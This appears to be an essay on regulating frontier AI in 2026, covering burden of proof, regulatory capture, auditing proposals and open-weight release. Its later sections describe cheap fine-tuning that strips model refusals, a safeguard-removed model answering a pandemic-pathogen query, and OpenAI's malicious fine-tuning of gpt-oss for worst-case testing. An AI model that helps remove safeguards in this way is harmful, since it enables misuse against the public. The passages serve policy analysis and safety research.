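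Delay also helps foreign competitors. President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June 2026 order because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI, according to the Hoover Institution. Carpenter and Ezell agree that developers might move to countries with looser rules, but they note that drug regulation did not become a race to the bottom. European countries once demanded less evidence than the United States, then moved towards the American standard. Foreign companies have a reason to comply with American rules if they want American customers, but this does not give a foreign government a reason to slow down a model that it wants for its own use.

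### Who gains from approval

Rules can lead to regulatory capture even when nobody designed them to favour particular companies. If compliance costs every developer $24 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends about 0.2% of it, while a company with $50 million spends almost half. Rogers cites a survey of manufacturers in which $24 million was the average cost of getting a Class II medical device to market. For Class III devices, the average was $75 million. When the FDA moved devices out of Class III, the firms with the least regulatory experience increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

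Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting smaller developers. California's SB 1047, in its final form, generally covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a company with that budget can afford some paperwork. The exemption needs regular revision because, as training becomes more efficient, cheaper models will acquire the same dangerous abilities. The regulator will then have to either leave those models unregulated or apply the rules to smaller firms.

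Regulators also depend on the companies for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Federal agencies employ tens of thousands of bank examiners, who see hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter, but nobody has comparable access to AI developers. A new AI regulator would probably borrow the companies' own tests, and companies have little reason to propose tests they expect to fail.

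Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten pointed to influence over academic research, and nine to control over information. The experts worried mainly that this influence would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. They were less concerned about the more familiar problem of large firms welcoming heavy rules because small rivals cannot afford them. The study records the opinions of a small group and does not measure how much influence companies had.

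A bill drafted by Anthropic fits the experts' worry better than the familiar story. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, after the company had circulated it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, whereas affirmative safety puts the burden of proof on the developer.

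Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Outside evaluators would check the companies, but they could certify themselves and accept payment from the companies they check. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

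Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses it. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and promised to revise the provisions on state law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not satisfied, and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that because mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

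Hashim does credit the draft with stronger provisions than the rival FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. But a leading developer used its access to lawmakers to ask for a lighter burden of proof, which weakens the claim that large AI companies want approval rules to keep out competitors. They could still benefit from such rules, and a company that can circulate its own bill could also try to shape an approval regime once Congress created one.

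### Officials with too much discretion

Ball worries at least as much about officials controlling companies as about companies influencing officials. He wrote that when the government restricted the newest models in June 2026, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He doubted that officials with no experience of frontier AI could write a good standard soon, or that the public would be allowed to read it. He also feared that if only selected organisations could use the best models, access would go to groups that already had economic and political power, including the federal government.

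Without a published standard, an official can favour one company over another without giving a reason that a court could easily test. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies try to stay on good terms with the FDA because their profits depend on future approvals. They see this as an advantage because it encourages good behaviour. But AI companies release models far more often, and a government could exploit their dependence on approval for purposes unrelated to safety.

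Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* covers Anthropic's clash with the Department of War over restrictions on the use of its models, a dispute about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A department in such a dispute would gain a great deal of leverage if the government could also hold up the company's next model, and it would be tempted to use it. Ball himself, however, attributed the June restrictions to legitimate security fears.

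Published thresholds, deadlines and a right of appeal would remove much of officials' discretion. But a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would bring some of it back, because officials would have to choose whose estimate of the worst risks to accept.

### Ball's alternative

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and Ball gave further reasons for the plan in June 2026. Companies produce many models, and may soon update them daily or keep a different version for each user, so a regulator would struggle to say which model it had approved. Some dangers also arise from models that a company uses only internally.

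Under Ball's plan, large developers would publish safety frameworks, as some state laws already require, and private auditors would check that the developers followed them. The government would license the auditors, who could specialise in subjects such as biological risk or cyberattacks. Private auditors could pay higher salaries than the government and might win more trust abroad. Congress could make certification compulsory or reward it, for example by giving certified companies some protection from lawsuits. Ball expects even voluntary certification to matter, because companies without it would struggle to find insurance or large corporate customers.

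This goes well beyond Thierer's reliance on existing law. Ball's views have also changed. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but supported California's disclosure law in 2025 after seeing what newer reasoning models could do. That year he told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that his main worry about AI governance was locking in a bad arrangement. By June 2026 he was calling for outside audits of the largest developers and criticising officials who had dismissed catastrophic risk. He has an interest in the outcome. When he wrote the essay he had agreed to join OpenAI, where he is now head of strategic futures, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He also disclosed an affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that promotes private auditing of this kind.

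Ball himself raises the objection that the auditors would only check companies against rules the companies had written. He answers that the leading developers are best placed to write good rules now, and that auditors would learn enough within a few years to help write common standards. Until then, a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it perfectly. Licensing would at least let the government remove auditors who sold easy approval, a power Anthropic's draft would not have given it.

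The offer of legal protection is harder to defend. Rogers found that devices became safer when manufacturers lost a similar protection. A later round of deregulation covered devices that had no such protection to lose, and it produced no detectable change in safety. Protection from lawsuits would harm the public least in catastrophes, where the damage would exceed what any company could pay. For ordinary injuries, it would remove an effective penalty, so Congress would do better to limit the protection to catastrophic harm or to reward certified companies in other ways, such as government contracts.

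If certification became compulsory, it would amount to a licence for the whole company. A developer would no longer need permission for each release, but losing its certificate could close its entire business. Officials who wanted to punish a developer could pressure the auditors they license.

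## The burden on open-weight models

Ball's auditors would check how a company runs its models, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) no longer runs it. A company that serves a model through its own website can watch for abuse, ban users, add a filter or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model on their own machines, where nobody logs the queries, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

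Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, cheaply removes the refusals that a developer built in. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 retraining Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B on a single graphics processor, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that removing the safeguards can take minutes. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered, though this doesn't show that the instructions would work.

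The developer of a closed model can argue that the model and its safeguards are safe together. An open-weight developer has to show that the most dangerous version anyone could make from the model is safe. It can't rely on outside controls, because users can remove them, or on the model's good behaviour, because users can train that away. This leaves mainly the argument that the model is incapable of causing serious harm, even if malicious users modify it.

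### What the legal texts require

California's SB 1047 spelled out this responsibility. The final version required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from a covered model and its "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and most fine-tuned copies. If someone's fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the result counted as a new covered model and that person became its developer. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. Lermen and colleagues had spent about $200, far below the $10 million threshold.

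The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Critics of the early drafts feared that this covered copies on other people's computers, which no developer could switch off. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it so that the requirement applied only to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The duty of care for derivatives remained, so a court could still have decided that publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model was itself careless.

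According to Hashim and colleagues, the December 2026 draft of the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release but would not require developers to get permission to publish a model. That difference matters less for open-weight models. In her office's announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government could use that power on a hosted model when the danger appeared, but it would have to stop an open-weight model before publication, with less evidence. A cautious Secretary would therefore have reason to block open-weight models more often.

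The draft's liability rules may matter more to open-weight developers than its release rules. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company that hosts an agent can restrict its tools and shut it down, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither. That developer would also want to know whether the model still legally counts as its own after someone else has retrained it.

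European law also limits its exemptions for open models. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that its transparency commitments do not apply to models under a qualifying free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. Its safety and security commitments apply to every developer of a systemic-risk model, whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

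### The case for open weights

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made the best-known argument that such rules concentrate power. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a proposal for licensing frontier models. Howard starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never cause harm. He argues that a developer can prevent misuse of a model only by keeping it behind a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

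People inside the company would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones. Everyone else who wanted power would try to get the model by bribery, blackmail or theft, or would spend about $100 million to train their own. Howard concludes that the most powerful technology would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous. He would instead regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment that prints DNA.

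Events in June 2026 support part of this. When the government restricted the newest models, selected organisations kept access and the public lost it. But access can also become concentrated without a licensing law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) says the leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

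Howard also thought that wide access would make people safer, because most people are not malicious and more experts could look for threats. This is plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it, but less so for biological weapons, because even many well-meaning biologists with a good model may not be able to produce a vaccine before an attacker's virus spreads.

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Slater (2026) reports in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed it. The signatories ask policymakers to address genuine risks with targeted measures. They argue that open weights contribute to security, that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that customers who hold the weights can control their own data and avoid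 dependence on one supplier. Slater similarly argues that open weights help privacy, because people who run a model themselves need not send sensitive information to anyone. Researchers also need weights to study a model's internals or to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights, since every company that runs its own model needs chips.

*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic did not sign. According to the AI education company SmarterX, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a paper denying that the company had ever wanted open models banned. Masnick was not persuaded, and in his headline he accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic has published no open weights and would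 face less competition if other developers stopped releasing theirs. This is a reason to examine its arguments closely, but it does not show that they are wrong.

Masnick worries mainly about foreign competition. Many of the leading open-weight models, such as Kimi and Qwen, come from China, and he thinks American restrictions would guarantee that developers build on foreign tools. The Manhattan Institute agrees that Chinese labs are already the default choice, and cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards. A national law can bind the cloud companies that host these models and the businesses that use them, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

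Blocking an American developer from publishing a model no more capable than Kimi K3 would achieve little. But publishing a model well ahead of everything people can already download would give everyone, including foreign developers, something new to build on. The argument from foreign competition is therefore weakest for the models that a safety duty is mainly meant to cover.

### Why irreversibility matters

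Supporters of affirmative safety think prior proof matters most for open release, because a developer can still publish after a delay but cannot undo a release that came too early. Özcan uses the same reasoning in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* to call for credible common standards, without which each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with access depending on demonstrated safety and on the setting. A developer could, for example, offer a model through its own service first, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if neither step revealed a serious danger. This would preserve much of the learning from use that Thierer and Ball value.

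### Testing the worst version

OpenAI tried to meet something like this burden in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The two models had about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. To imitate a skilled attacker, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

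For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating threats and trained gpt-oss on them with access to a web browser, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system. After this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model nearly matched the trained gpt-oss without any malicious training of its own. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

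This comparison is much more informative than testing whether the released version refuses bad requests, but it does not estimate the probability of a disaster, so it could not show that the risk was below 1 in 100,000. It also relied on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was safe enough. The tests used questions and exercises instead of real attacks, and the result was the worst that one team could achieve with the methods of 2025. People can still download gpt-oss, and anyone who retrains it now can use better methods and tools.

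Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions related to biological threats, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

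The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had generally not withstood more than a few dozen steps.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and an attacker could do this with a search tool. The larger gpt-oss model was about 17 times the size of the filtered models, and a more capable model may work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because a model that knows nothing about software flaws is also a poor programmer. Filtering therefore supports an argument from inability only for some biological knowledge, and only when the model lacks good sources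 and can't work out the missing information itself.

### Risk compared with what?

OpenAI's comparison with existing open models relied on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, weighed the marginal risk of open models against their benefits. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* explains that the agency recommended collecting and evaluating evidence before acting. It called for no immediate restrictions but left open the option of imposing them later.

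The standard is sensible for a single decision. If a would-be attacker can already download an equally useful model, blocking another one prevents little harm. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by no more than 5% compared with existing models. Fifteen successive releases at that limit would double the chance (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), even though every developer complied. A release from a country without such a rule would raise the baseline too.

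Measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do without AI, would prevent this. But once earlier models had used up the allowed increase in risk, the regulator would have to reject a new model that added no danger. The regulator could use both tests, measuring how much risk each release adds and separately tracking the total. A rising total would justify more spending on defences and stricter limits on releases that would raise it further.

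SB 1047 partly dealt with this problem. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain from sources other than covered models, so one large developer could not defend its release by pointing to another's. The exclusion applied only to information, however, and much of the danger from a capable agent comes from the actions it can take.

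### Exemptions and safe harbours

Exempting small developers protects volunteers, universities and start-ups. The draft Great American AI Act would require "large frontier developers" to publish safety frameworks, much as state laws do, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The news site ArcaMax reports that the threshold is $500 million in revenue the previous year. But a company's revenue is a poor measure of what people can do with its model. A well-funded start-up with few customers could publish a dangerous model and stay below the threshold, while a large company would have duties even if its open models were far behind the frontier. An exemption based on a model's tested capabilities would fit the risk better, though the tests cost money.

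Slater would match duties to what each party knows and controls, and cites California's recent revision of its Digital Age Assurance Act. The 2025 act required operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps, but volunteers who maintain versions of Linux often have no user accounts to link an age to. Legislators exempted distributors whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software, and clarified that the law did not cover mere components. Colorado took a similar approach.

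That solution worked because companies with the necessary infrastructure could still carry out the age checks. When someone runs a retrained AI model at home, there may be no other company able to prevent misuse. Slater's principle would still help divide responsibility for ordinary harms, with the original developer answering for the model it published and a business answering for the product it built. But the original developer's decision to publish may be the last chance anyone has to prevent a catastrophe.

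California's SB 1000 tries a different compromise, requiring AI-generated content to carry a disclosure that is permanent or extremely difficult to remove, where technically feasible. The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* objects that anyone with the weights needs only an afternoon to remove the feature that adds the disclosure. The bill doesn't make clear whether the feasibility clause exempts open models entirely or publishing them is illegal. Legislators who want to allow open release would do better to exempt it explicitly than to leave developers guessing what a court will consider feasible.

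The leading labs want a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would protect them from penalties when they cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection if the labs release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

This proposal aims to increase the number of open models, but it still imposes a burden of proof. It does not protect developers from lawsuits over what others do with the weights. Its value also depends on whether evaluators test the model after trying to make it dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Releasing the weights some months after the hosted model would also give evaluators a record of real use. But the proposal appeals only to companies that need relief from American antitrust law, so it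 gives Chinese labs no reason to submit their models for evaluation.
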